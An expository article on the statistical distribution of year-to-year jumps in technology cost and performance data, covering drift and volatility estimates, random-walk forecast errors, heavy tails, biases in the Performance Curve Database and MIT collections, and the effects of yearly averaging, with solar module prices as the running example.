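# The Statistical Distribution of Jump Sizes in Technology Performance Data

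## Performance curves, annual changes and what counts as a jump

A performance curve plots a technology's cost or performance against either time or cumulative production, the total quantity ever made. Theodore Wright described one for aircraft in 1936, and researchers have since collected them for goods as different as transistors, beer and polyester fibre. In many of these curves, the technology gets cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. None of the curves is smooth. In some years the price hardly changes, in others it rises, and occasionally it falls as much in one year as it normally would in five or ten.

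Researchers study the distribution of jump sizes to learn how common these large yearly changes are and what sort of process produces them. Energy planners care because their plans depend on falling prices. People who study artificial intelligence want to know whether AI performance is likely to jump, and the research group AI Impacts collected historical cases for this purpose in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

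### From prices to log changes

Solar modules (the panels without installation) have a long and well-studied curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimate in *How predictable is technological progress?* that module prices have fallen by an average of about 10% a year since 1980. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources into one inflation-adjusted series starting in 1975, and Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) has an earlier version of it in 2021 dollars. Six of its prices are enough to work through the arithmetic.

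| Year | Price per watt | Change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $31.88 | | |
| 1981 | $25.49 | −20.0% | −0.224 |
| 1982 | $22.90 | −10.2% | −0.107 |
| 1983 | $18.49 | −19.3% | −0.214 |
| 1984 | $17.18 | −7.1% | −0.073 |
| 1985 | $15.00 | −12.7% | −0.136 |

The log change in the last column is the natural logarithm of one year's price minus that of the previous year's price. It nearly equals the percentage change when the movement is small, which Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* lists as one reason to use logarithms in forecasting. The two differ more for large movements, so a log change of −0.62 is a fall of 46%.

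Log changes are a better measure here than dollar or percentage changes. The price fell by $6.39 in 1981 and by only 82 cents in 2012, yet the 2012 fall was more than twice as large in proportion. Percentage changes show proportion but do not add up over time. A price that halves and then doubles is back where it started, but its percentage changes, −50% and +100%, sum to +50%, while its log changes, −0.69 and +0.69, sum to zero. Logarithms also turn a steady percentage decline into a straight line, which makes departures from it easy to see and measure.

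The drift, μ, is the average yearly log change in the column, here −0.151. It depends only on the 1980 and 1985 prices, because the prices in between cancel out when the log changes are added. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the log changes, here 0.066. The five changes differ from the drift by −0.073, +0.044, −0.063, +0.077 and +0.015. The squares of these differences are added and divided by four, and K is the square root of the result. The divisor is one less than the number of changes because the drift was calculated from the same five figures.

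Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Solar prices therefore fell faster than usual in the early 1980s, and their yearly changes varied much less. Five changes are a short estimation window (the number of past yearly changes used for an estimate, written m), and anyone who had taken 0.066 as the true volatility in 1985 would have badly underestimated how much later price changes would vary.

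### Moore's law and Wright's law

If the drift is constant, a technology's cost follows the general form of Moore's law and falls exponentially with time, p = B·exp(μt), where B is a constant and μ is negative. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time, p = B·x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a positive constant, so every doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) notes that this relationship is also called an "experience curve" or "learning curve".

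Under Moore's law technology improves with time, whereas under Wright's law it improves with cumulative production. The two are hard to separate in data because, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Moore's law implies Wright's law with w = |μ|/g. Solar modules fit this pattern. Between 1980 and 2000 their cumulative capacity grew 138-fold, or 0.247 a year in logarithms, while their price fell by 0.086 a year, so w was about 0.35 and the price fell 22% with each doubling of capacity. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found roughly exponential production growth in almost all of 62 technologies, and the two laws forecast about equally well. Their forecasts will diverge once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast that solar electricity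 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law in plausible decarbonisation scenarios.

### Shocks that last and shocks that fade

Real prices scatter around either law, and the form of the scatter matters a great deal for jumps. One way to add noise to Moore's law is the random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the natural logarithm of cost and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the previous year ended. The older habit was to draw a fixed trend line and let prices scatter about it,

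y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t),

where e(t) is that year's distance from the line and has no bearing on the next year's.

For example, a product might cost $100 and have a drift of −0.10, with a shock of −0.40 in year 1 and no shocks afterwards.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | $90.5 | $81.9 | $74.1 |
| Random walk | $60.7 | $54.9 | $49.7 |
| Fixed trend | $60.7 | $81.9 | $74.1 |

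On the random walk, the product stays a third cheaper than it would otherwise have been. With a fixed trend, the price rises by 35% in year 2 and is back on its trend. The log changes are −0.50, −0.10 and −0.10 on the random walk, and −0.50, +0.30 and −0.10 about the fixed trend. A mistyped price or an odd batch of sales data produces the second pattern, so one bad figure can add two large changes to a data set, a false improvement and a false setback.

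Forecast uncertainty also differs between the two models. Shocks accumulate in a random walk, so even if μ and K are known exactly, the standard deviation of the forecast error τ years ahead is K√τ. For solar modules, with K at 0.15, it is 0.15 after one year and 0.45 after nine. If the data instead varied around a known fixed trend, the standard deviation would be the same at every horizon. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk, mainly because it forecast better when they tested it on past data.

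### Normal and heavy tails

Nothing so far determines how large n(t) can be. The usual assumption is that it follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that tends to arise when many small independent influences add together. The tails of this distribution, the regions far from the average, thin out extremely fast. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal distribution with the same variance.

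The Student t distribution is a convenient example. It is also bell-shaped, and its shape depends on a parameter called degrees of freedom (df). When df is high, the distribution is almost normal; as df falls, the tails grow heavier. The variance is df/(df−2), which is infinite at two degrees of freedom, so volatility is no longer a meaningful number there. At three degrees of freedom the variance is 3, and dividing by √3 gives the distribution the same variance as a standard normal. The chance of landing at least k standard deviations above the average is then (1/π)·[arctan(1/k) − k/(1+k²)]. The table compares this with the normal case, counting only deviations above the average because a jump in progress is an unexpectedly large improvement.

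| Size of surprise | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 130 billion trillion | 1 in 4,770 |

Fifty technologies followed for twenty years give a thousand yearly changes. Among these, a shock of five standard deviations should almost never occur if shocks are normally distributed, but we would expect one or two if they follow the Student t distribution.

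The two curves give similar chances of a moderately large surprise. The chance of one of at least two standard deviations is 2.3% under the normal distribution and 2.0% under this Student t. But 82% of years fall within one standard deviation of the average under the Student t, compared with 68% under the normal, so a technology with heavy-tailed changes can look steady for decades. A short record without large surprises is therefore weak evidence that the tails are thin.

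A Student t can appear even when the shocks are normal, because the analyst has to estimate the volatility, K, from a few years of data. Farmer and Lafond show that forecast errors from a random walk with normal shocks, once divided by the estimated volatility and adjusted for the horizon, follow a Student t with m−1 degrees of freedom. Some shocks look extreme only because the estimate of K is too small. With the solar figures, a shock of 0.30 is two standard deviations if K is 0.15, but about 4.5 if K is 0.066.

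### Measuring a jump in years

Most people find it easier to think of a leap as "ten years of progress at once" than as a number of standard deviations. An N-year jump is a single year in which a technology gains as much as N years at its earlier average rate would have brought. Its log change is N times μ. One year's worth of that was due anyway, so the surprise is (N−1)|μ|, and dividing by the volatility gives the standardised size:

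z = (N−1)|μ|/K.

Subtracting one matches the method in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. In its worked example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is a hundred years of progress in five, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same method, a ten-year discontinuity in yearly data is an eleven-year jump. AI Impacts notes discontinuities of more than ten years and labels those of a hundred or more "large".

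The size of a jump in years of progress does not measure how improbable it is. With Farmer and Lafond's estimates for solar modules, a ten-year jump has z = 9 × 0.10/0.15 = 6. For transistors (drift −0.50, volatility 0.24), z is about 19, and the price would have to fall to less than a hundredth of its former level within a year. For primary aluminium (drift −0.02, volatility 0.08), a ten-year jump is a price fall of 18% and z is only a little over 2. Ordinary noise would produce such a fall once or twice a century, so a slow, noisy technology will occasionally show a ten-year jump without any new invention.

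Much also depends on the figures one starts from, as the solar price of 2012 shows. In Gapminder's series, the price fell from $1.77 to $0.95 that year, a log change of −0.62. From 1980 to 2011 the same series had a drift of −0.093 and a volatility of 0.099, so this was a 6.6-year jump with a z of 5.3. The probability of a fall at least this large is about 1 in 19 million under a normal distribution and 1 in 740 under the Student t above. Rapid growth in production explains little of the fall. Cumulative capacity rose by 41% that year, which at the learning rate of 1980 to 2000 would have lowered the price by about 11%.

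A different data set shows a much smaller drop. Our World in Data takes its prices from 2010 onward from European benchmarks, which tracked a thin-film type of module until late 2013. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys shipments, and in EIA's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22* the price fell from $1.59 to $1.15, without adjustment for inflation. Measured against the same drift and volatility, this log change of −0.32 is a jump of 3.5 years with a z of 2.3, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 100 under a normal distribution. The two series cover different markets and products, so both could be accurate, but an analyst who had only the European prices would have found an extremely unlikely event in what was a fairly good year by the American figures.

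### Three readings of a large change

In Gapminder's series, the 2012 fall was one of several in a row. The price was nearly the same in 2008 as in 2004, then fell every year from 2009 to 2013, with log changes of −0.40, −0.25, −0.20, −0.62 and −0.26. Researchers can interpret a series of falls like this, or any single large change, in three ways.

If jumps are ordinary noise, a large change is a big draw from the same thin-tailed distribution as every other year's price shock, and the drift is unchanged. If progress comes in irregular steps, the shocks have a heavy-tailed distribution, and an occasional enormous one is normal for the technology. If the change is a structural break, the process behind the series has changed, through a one-time shift in level or a new drift that continues in later years. Statisticians have developed tests for structural breaks.

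## What the technology performance databases contain and leave out

A single technology's record is usually too short to show which of the three readings is right, so researchers pool the yearly changes of many technologies. Much of this work uses the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. How its builders found and measured their series affects how many jumps researchers can detect and how large those jumps look.

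### The Performance Curve Database

Béla Nagy and his collaborators built the database to improve forecasting. In an abstract published by the Oxford Martin School, Nagy explained that company strategies, industry roadmaps and government policies often depend on forecasts of what a technology will be able to do. Long series matter more for forecasting than a representative sample, and the team took what they could find in research articles, government reports and market research. They wrote that they included all available data "with minimal constraints applied". Each series had to use the same unit throughout, include production as well as price or cost, and cover at least ten years without a gap. Sixty-two technologies qualified, with records of 10 to 39 years.

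The same paper states that the data "almost certainly contain significant measurement and estimation errors", and it pools many independent series so that the errors cancel. This works for an average such as the drift, but measurement error still inflates a count of jumps, because a single wrong figure creates two false changes that errors in other series cannot remove.

Farmer and Lafond started from this database, added a few series from elsewhere, removed technologies that were too similar to each other, and ended with 66. The shortest record covers 8 years (sorbitol, a sweetener) and the longest 79 (milk in the United States). About half cover 16 years or fewer. The units vary widely. For example, Baselight, a data platform that has a copy of the database, lists urea in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. These differences don't affect log changes,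 because a constant unit cancels in the subtraction.

The mix of industries matters more. Forty-three of the 66 series are chemicals, counting metals such as aluminium, and Farmer and Lafond explain that the chemical data stop abruptly because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The typical entry is the price of an industrial chemical in the fifteen years or so before that date. Many of these chemicals are petroleum products, and oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, so the series end just before what was probably the largest shock their makers ever faced. Leaving out that shock makes large changes look rarer, at least for cost increases.

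Some near-duplicates also remain among the 66 series left after pruning, including two series each for low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium. Where two such series overlap in time, an analyst who pools them may count the same event twice.

### From 66 technologies to 53

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they ran a one-sided t-test on the log changes of each series. They dropped thirteen technologies for which the test could not reject zero drift at the 10% level, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, US corn, refined cane sugar and Brazilian ethanol.

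| Sector | Original series | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 4 | 39 |
| Energy | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Genomics | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The test removed most of the energy technologies and hardly any of the chemicals, which went from 65% of the sample to 74%.

A technology can fail such a test because it is not improving. The cost of nuclear electricity, for example, rose by an average of 0.13 a year in logarithms. But it can also fail because its price is noisy. For a falling cost, the test statistic is

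t = |μ|√n/K,

where n is the number of yearly changes, and a high volatility lowers it just as a slow drift does. US milk and US corn both have a drift of −0.02. Milk has a volatility of 0.02 and passes easily. Corn has a volatility of 0.17 and fails, and with 33 yearly changes it would have needed a drift of nearly −0.04 to pass.

N-year jumps are also most likely in technologies like corn. A ten-year jump in the price of corn takes a surprise of only about 1.1 standard deviations, which normally distributed noise would produce roughly every seven years. A ten-year jump for milk would take a surprise of nine standard deviations. There are fewer ten-year jumps among the 53 technologies than among the 66 because the smaller set leaves out the noisiest slow improvers.

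The test also tends to exclude technologies that improve in leaps. Suppose a cost falls by some amount J in one year and stays the same in all the others. Its drift is J/n in size, its volatility is J/√n, and t equals exactly 1, regardless of the size of the leap or the length of the record. The test never passes a value below 1.28, so a technology that made all its progress in a single leap would always fail, while one with two equal leaps would just pass. Perhaps none of the thirteen was such a case, but the test would have removed any that was in the data.

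Magnesium shows how much the result can depend on the period covered. Of its two series, the 40-year one has a drift of −0.04 and passes, while the 19-year one has a drift of almost zero and fails.

Farmer and Lafond checked their choice of data by repeating their forecast test on random halves of the sample, and they found much the same pattern of errors. This is good evidence that their results don't depend on a few technologies. However, the check can't show how the filter affected the results, because they drew every half from the 53 technologies that had already passed it.

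### Collections that record technical performance

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have collected figures on what technologies can do, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Koh and Magee began with information technology in 2006 and extended the approach to energy technology in 2008. Lafond cites both papers in a review chapter, *Forecasting Technological Progress*. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) continued the work in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, and Triulzi and Magee (2020) describe its fullest version in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. They define a domain as a set of devices that serve the same function by the same scientific principles, so incandescent lamps and LEDs are separate domains.

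Like the Santa Fe group, the MIT researchers chose series for their availability and length. Their 30 domains have only 398 observations in total, about 13 each, often spread over very long periods. Electrical telecommunication has ten figures between 1858 and 1983, and incandescent lighting has nine between 1883 and 1990, an average of 13 years apart. An analyst will find enormous jumps if they treat each difference as a single step, and none if they spread it evenly over the missing years. Only a few series, such as hybrid corn and solar power, have close to yearly data.

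The choice of measure also affects the size of the jumps. The MIT measure for industrial 3D printing multiplies printing speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. A new machine that is better by a factor of 1.2 on each of the five counts scores 2.5 times as high as the old one, so five modest gains appear in the data as one large jump.

Triulzi and Magee estimate a domain's rate of improvement by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of only the record-breaking figures. The lines fit well, with time explaining between 73% and 99% of the variation. But a series of records can never fall. Almost any series that only rises will lie fairly close to a rising line, so the good fit is weak evidence that the technologies improved smoothly.

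A third collection comes from marketing research. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They used 25, because one had only a single observation. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, and found figures for 804 of a possible 901 technology-years (one technology observed for one year). They used these data to test a model in which technologies improve in steps separated by waits.

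Several of the researchers' rules affect how step-like the data look. If a year was missing and a later source confirmed that performance had not changed, they filled the gap with the old value. If performance had changed, they left the intervening years blank. Flat stretches are therefore complete, but several small improvements during a gap can appear as one large one. Overlooking a product has the same effect. But where two sources disagreed, they chose the figure more consistent with the rest of the series, which will sometimes have replaced a real jump with a smoother value.

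The performance databases differ most from the Santa Fe data in that they record the best product rather than an industry average. If a new type of memory chip costs half as much per bit as the old one and captures 20%, 50%, 80% and then 100% of sales over four years, a record of the best product shows one log change of −0.69. The average price, starting from 100, falls to 90, 75, 60 and 50, with log changes of −0.11, −0.18, −0.22 and −0.18. A sudden invention can thus appear as a single step in one database and as four unremarkable years in another. Researchers who use performance data and researchers who use cost data could therefore disagree about how abruptly technology improves without either having made a mistake.

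### Current copies and planned additions

Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) offers the 66 series for download and lists their original sources. The figures run from 1929 to 2013, and nobody has extended this copy since it appeared, so it omits the later fall in solar prices. It also has no data on AI. Triulzi and Magee have made the MIT series public too, in *Technology performance time-series and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (2020), though most of those series end before 2010.

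Researchers at the University of Oxford are preparing a successor. Doyne Farmer leads INET Oxford's *Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change*, which will collect data on the energy transition and AI. For AI, it plans to track how quickly the tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Our World in Data will host the resource.

The group's most recent database records how widely people use technologies and does not directly measure jumps in cost or performance. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and showed that their adoption follows S-curves of very similar shape. Because the database covers only mature technologies, it leaves out those that never caught on.

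### Failures, replacements and early years

The cost data also include few failed technologies. A product that left the market after five years could not meet the ten-year rule, and statisticians rarely publish long price series for goods that few people buy. Nagy and colleagues report that annual production seldom fell much in any of their series, as one would expect of a collection of successful technologies.

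Failed technologies probably had more stalls and cost increases than successful ones, so the databases understate setbacks and overstate the average rate of improvement. An improvement must then be larger to count as an N-year jump. The effect on the frequency of large improvements is less clear. Some technologies may have survived because of a lucky early leap, in which case a sample of survivors contains too many leaps. Others may have made a leap in the laboratory but failed in the market for unrelated reasons, and the databases would miss those leaps. I know of no count of either kind.

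The databases also leave out the gains made when one technology replaces another. The transistor series begins with transistors, so it cannot show the gain from replacing vacuum tubes. The MIT definition has the same effect, since a device that works by a new scientific principle belongs to a new domain. The electrical telecommunication series ends in 1983 and the optical series begins in 1988, so neither includes the gain from moving between them. Sood and colleagues likewise keep separate records for rival technologies within a market. If large jumps mainly happen when one technology replaces another, all three collections will understate them. A series for the function as a whole, such as the lowest cost of sending a bit of data by any available technology, would include these jumps.

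Most series also start some years after the technology did. Farmer and Lafond report that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. Their yearly series covers only the last 33 of those 57 years. At its drift of −0.10 a year, the price fell about 27-fold over that period, so it had fallen roughly 85-fold in the 24 years before 1980. The average log change in the early years was about −0.19 a year, nearly twice the later rate. The two end points alone don't show whether the early decline was steady or came in a few leaps. But new products sell in small numbers, and a single improved design or new factory can change the average price a great deal, so the missing years probably included more than their share of large changes.

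### Prices, costs and quality

Most of Farmer and Lafond's series are costs, but a few are prices, which also include the seller's profit margin. The log change in a price is the log change in cost plus the log change in the ratio of price to cost, and changes in that ratio can create jumps. A manufacturer whose costs fall by 10% a year might hold its price for three years and then, when a rival appears, cut it by 34% to restore the old margin. The price data would show four years of progress as a single jump, although the cost fell steadily. A seller can also hide a sudden drop in cost by keeping the saving as profit. Farmer and Lafond regard the mixture of prices and costs as a source of extra noise. It probably adds more jumps than it hides, because margins move with shortages, gluts and price wars.

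Changes in quality mostly work in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, which improved dramatically while the series recorded only their price. If next year's set is twice as good and costs the same, the log price does not change, but the log of the price per unit of quality falls by 0.69. Unadjusted series therefore miss leaps in quality and understate the drift. Economists can correct for this with hedonic regressions, which estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a product, but these need data on the features. Farmer and Lafond judged this too much work for their whole collection and noted that excluding every doubtful series would leave little data.

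Improvements in quality can also look like setbacks in price data. The cost of coal and nuclear electricity rose in part because cleaner and safer power stations cost more to build, and a price per kilowatt-hour does not measure those improvements. Conversely, if buyers switch to a cheaper, inferior version of a product, the average price falls without any technical progress.

### What yearly averaging does to a jump

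Farmer and Lafond mention that many of their yearly figures are averages over the year. Such averaging makes successive changes correlated even when those of the original series are independent. Working (1960) derived this effect for a random walk in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, and Crawley (2019) summarises it in *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation*.

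Yearly averages can split a sudden change across two years. If a price drops from $100 to $50 in the middle of a year and stays there, the yearly averages are $100, $75 and $50, so a one-day fall appears as two log changes of −0.29 and −0.41. More generally, when the yearly values are averages of logarithms, a lasting shock that arrives a fraction f of the way through a year contributes 1−f of its size to that year's change and f to the next year's. Splitting the shock makes the changes smaller. It also makes neighbouring changes more similar, because both parts have the same sign.

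Averaging over all possible arrival times gives the size of both effects. If the true yearly variance is K², the recorded variance is K² times the average of (1−f)² + f². That average is 2/3, so the recorded volatility is 0.82K. The covariance between one year's change and the next is K² times the average of f(1−f), which is 1/6. Dividing 1/6 by 2/3 gives an autocorrelation, or correlation between successive changes, of 1/4. Ahmad and Paya (2020) derived exact formulas of this kind for different degrees of averaging and found that exchange rate data fit them.

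Farmer and Lafond allow for correlated changes with a moving-average model, in which each year's log change is

μ + v(t) + θv(t−1),

where v(t) is a new random shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. The autocorrelation in this model is θ/(1+θ²). It equals 1/4 when θ = 2−√3, or about 0.27. The mean value of θ that Farmer and Lafond estimated from their technologies is also 0.27.

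The match is suggestive, but the estimate is rough. The values have a standard deviation of 0.35 across 45 technologies, so the mean has a standard error of about 0.05 even if the technologies are independent. Farmer and Lafond also excluded eight series whose estimates were at the extremes of +1 or −1, a sign that the fitting had gone wrong. With those included, the mean would be 0.19. In their forecast test, a larger value of 0.63 matched the errors best. Averaging probably explains only part of the correlation in technology costs.

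Averaging affects the study of jumps most when they are measured in years of progress. A jump can fall at any time of year, and averaging splits it across two annual changes, the larger of which contains three-quarters of it on average. A jump worth twelve years of progress will typically appear as about nine, or as two of about six if it comes in mid-year. Either way, it would fall below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. The reduction is smaller in standard deviations, typically only 8%, because averaging also shrinks the volatility (0.75/0.82 ≈ 0.92). Averaging moves part of each shock into the next year without removing it, so putting the recorded volatility into the formula K√τ gives a long-range forecast spread that is 18% too narrow.

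The series for the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome is not smoothed in this way, because Farmer and Lafond used the figure for a single month each year. Its volatility is 0.83, compared with 0.38 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Yearly averaging might have lowered the sequencing volatility to about 0.68, still far above DRAM's.

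## The view that jumps are ordinary noise around a steady trend

On the simplest reading, a large yearly change is an ordinary shock that happened to be big. Researchers who favour this reading usually try to show that a forecaster who assumed only a steady trend and normal noise would have correctly predicted the size of their errors, rather than explain individual jumps. If that holds for dozens of technologies, there is little left for sudden inventions or changes of trend to explain.

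### Comparing the trends

Nagy and colleagues first compared six formulas for the trend on their 62 technologies. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. In Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production instead of cumulative production, so progress comes purely from economies of scale. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula combines annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's combines cumulative production and time.

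The team tested these formulas by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. For each technology and each past year, they fitted every formula to the earlier data, forecast the cost in every later year, and measured the error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast badly and erratically. This is typical of overfitting, where a formula has enough freedom to fit chance variations in the data. The team dropped it and kept about 7,500 forecasts from each of the other five.

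These five performed almost equally well. Wright's law was the best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse on short-range forecasts, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's did worse on long-range ones. For all five, the square root of the error's size started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. In the middle of that range, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty. Some technologies were harder to forecast than others, but none was extremely different. All but one fell inside the region that should hold 95% of them if such differences are normally distributed.

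Regular errors can still be larger than noise would produce. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that it is generally unclear whether a forecast error is statistically large or small, and that it may not make sense to combine errors from volatile and calm technologies. For example, a 30% error in forecasting next year's price would be ordinary for DRAM but very surprising for milk.

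Nagy and colleagues also forecast from a fixed trend line. They considered starting each forecast from the latest price, as a random walk does, but kept the line because earlier writers had presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors. The choice matters most when the latest price is far from the line. In 2009, solar costs were well above their trend line, partly because materials had become expensive, so Nagy and colleagues forecast a sharp drop for the following year. Module prices fell steeply over the next few years, and a random walk with solar's usual drift would have forecast a much smaller decline.

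Solar was atypical in this respect. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk had an advantage on average across many technologies, and that this advantage was largest at short horizons. Most technologies' records are too short for formal tests of whether shocks last, so forecasting performance was the best evidence available. The random walk also let them calculate how large the errors should be at each horizon, whereas the earlier team had needed ad hoc assumptions to combine horizons.

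### How large the errors should be

Suppose a technology follows a random walk with drift, and a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m log changes. Call this estimate μ̂. The forecast of the log cost τ years ahead is

y(t) + μ̂τ,

and the value that actually occurs is

y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves the error:

τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

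The forecaster has therefore made a mistake about the drift, which counts once for every year of the forecast, and has also missed the new shocks. There are τ new shocks, each with variance K², and because they are independent their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The mistake about the drift comes from past shocks and the rest of the error from future ones, so these two parts are independent as well. The total variance is

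K²(τ + τ²/m).

The second term grows with the square of the horizon and can become very large when m is small. For example, a leap of −0.40 inside a five-year window lowers the estimated drift by 0.08 a year. A ten-year forecast is then too low by 0.80, twice the size of the leap. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the window.

For solar modules (μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33), a 17-year forecast for 2030 starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. Its central value is 0.82 × exp(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, so the standard deviation is 0.76, and the 95% range runs from about 3 to 67 cents. For the price in 2030 to be no lower than in 2013, the error would have to be at least 1.7/0.76 = 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of just over 1%.

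This variance formula holds for any independent shocks with the same finite variance, whether normal or heavy-tailed. If forecast errors grow with the horizon as the formula implies, that supports a steady drift with lasting, independent shocks, but it is not evidence about how heavy the tails are.

Normality matters when the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K. If the shocks are normal, the error divided by K√(τ + τ²/m) follows a standard normal distribution. With the estimated K in place of the true one, the ratio follows a Student t distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom.

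With five changes, the Student t has four degrees of freedom. A cost then has about a 1 in 270 chance of exceeding its forecast by at least five of these units, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under a normal distribution.

The average squared error, in units of the estimated variance, is

[(m−1)/(m−3)] × (τ + τ²/m).

With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 at one year, 60 at ten and 200 at twenty. It does not depend on any technology's drift or volatility, so Farmer and Lafond could pool errors from technologies as different as transistors and beer and compare them with one curve.

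### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond assumed that every technology follows the same kind of process, with its own drift and volatility. They used m = 5, so each forecast drew on only six years of costs. Such a short window makes for poor forecasts, but it allowed them to make 8,212. They used the 6,391 with horizons of no more than 20 years and found that including longer horizons made little difference.

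The 6,391 forecasts are far from independent, because they are built from only about 950 yearly changes, and a single bad year affects every forecast that spans it. The number of forecasts for each technology also grows with the square of its record's length. Sorbitol, with eight years of data, supplies three, while milk supplies 1,270, or a fifth of the total. Milk, primary magnesium, primary aluminium, transistors, DRAM and solar modules together supply 55%. Farmer and Lafond found that the results stayed qualitatively the same when they gave each technology equal weight.

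To allow for the overlap, they simulated the whole data set many times, with new random shocks each time. In each simulation, they generated an artificial cost series for every technology with the same length, drift and volatility as the real one, then made the same forecasts from it. This showed how much the results could vary by chance alone.

The simple random walk with independent shocks produced simulated squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, a difference far too large to be chance. But the real errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate expected from a random walk. Farmer and Lafond had thought it quite plausible that shocks would have "long memory", with effects on later changes that fade so slowly that errors grow faster than in a random walk, but they found no strong sign of it. The errors also shrank with longer estimation windows, roughly as they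 would if drift and volatility were constant.

### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond closed the gap with the moving-average model, in which a share θ of each shock carries over into the following year. A shock v now changes the log cost by v this year and by θv next year, and the total, (1+θ)v, is permanent. Over a long horizon, each shock therefore contributes a variance of (1+θ)² times its own. The yearly changes show only (1+θ²) times it, because two different shocks contribute to each year's change. As Lafond and colleagues note, for long horizons and long windows the error variance is approximately

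K² × [(1+θ)²/(1+θ²)] × (τ + τ²/m).

The new factor is 1 for independent shocks, 1.47 for θ = 0.25 and 1.90 for θ = 0.63. Farmer and Lafond tried different values of θ in their simulations, and 0.63 came closest to the real errors across all twenty horizons. The factor reaches its maximum of 2 at θ = 1. Short windows raise the measured errors a little further, because correlated changes resemble each other and make the volatility estimate too low. Even so, if the real errors had been much larger, no value of θ would have explained them. Farmer and Lafond count the existence of a suitable value in the model's favour.

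Carry-over makes a run of good years more likely, and such a run can look like a jump. Suppose a technology with a drift of −0.10 and θ = 0.63 receives one shock of −0.30. Its log change is −0.40 in the first year and −0.29 in the second, after which it returns to −0.10. The cost halves in two years, instead of falling by the usual 18%. An analyst who assumed that each year was independent would see two large surprises in a row and might suspect that the trend had changed, even though a single shock caused both and the drift stayed the same.

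The fall in solar prices from 2008 to 2013 can be used to test this view. In Gapminder's series, the log price fell by 1.73 over those five years. From 1980 to 2013, the same series had a drift of about −0.114 a year and a volatility of about 0.135. The drift accounts for a fall of 0.57 over five years, so the actual fall exceeded the trend by 1.16.

| Period | Surprise | Probability, independent shocks | Probability, θ = 0.63 |
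|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | −1.16 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 2004 to 2013 | −0.70 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 10 |

Correlated shocks make the five-year fall almost thirty times as likely. The fall is still rare, but less rare than 1 in 600, because these five years were the most striking of 29 possible five-year periods. The second row starts four years earlier, before the price stalled, and over that longer period solar did well but not exceptionally. A steady trend with noise can account for the period as a whole. But positive carry-over would not cause a stall followed by a catch-up, which looks more like the result of a temporary shortage of materials that ended.

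Carry-over does much less to explain the largest single-year change, the 2012 fall. Even when the volatility is calculated from data that include that year, the fall was 3.7 standard deviations below the drift, and normal noise would produce one that large with a probability of about 1 in 11,000. Carry-over can spread one shock over two years, but a leap within a single year still requires a very large shock. Normal noise therefore explains runs of rapid progress better than it explains isolated leaps.

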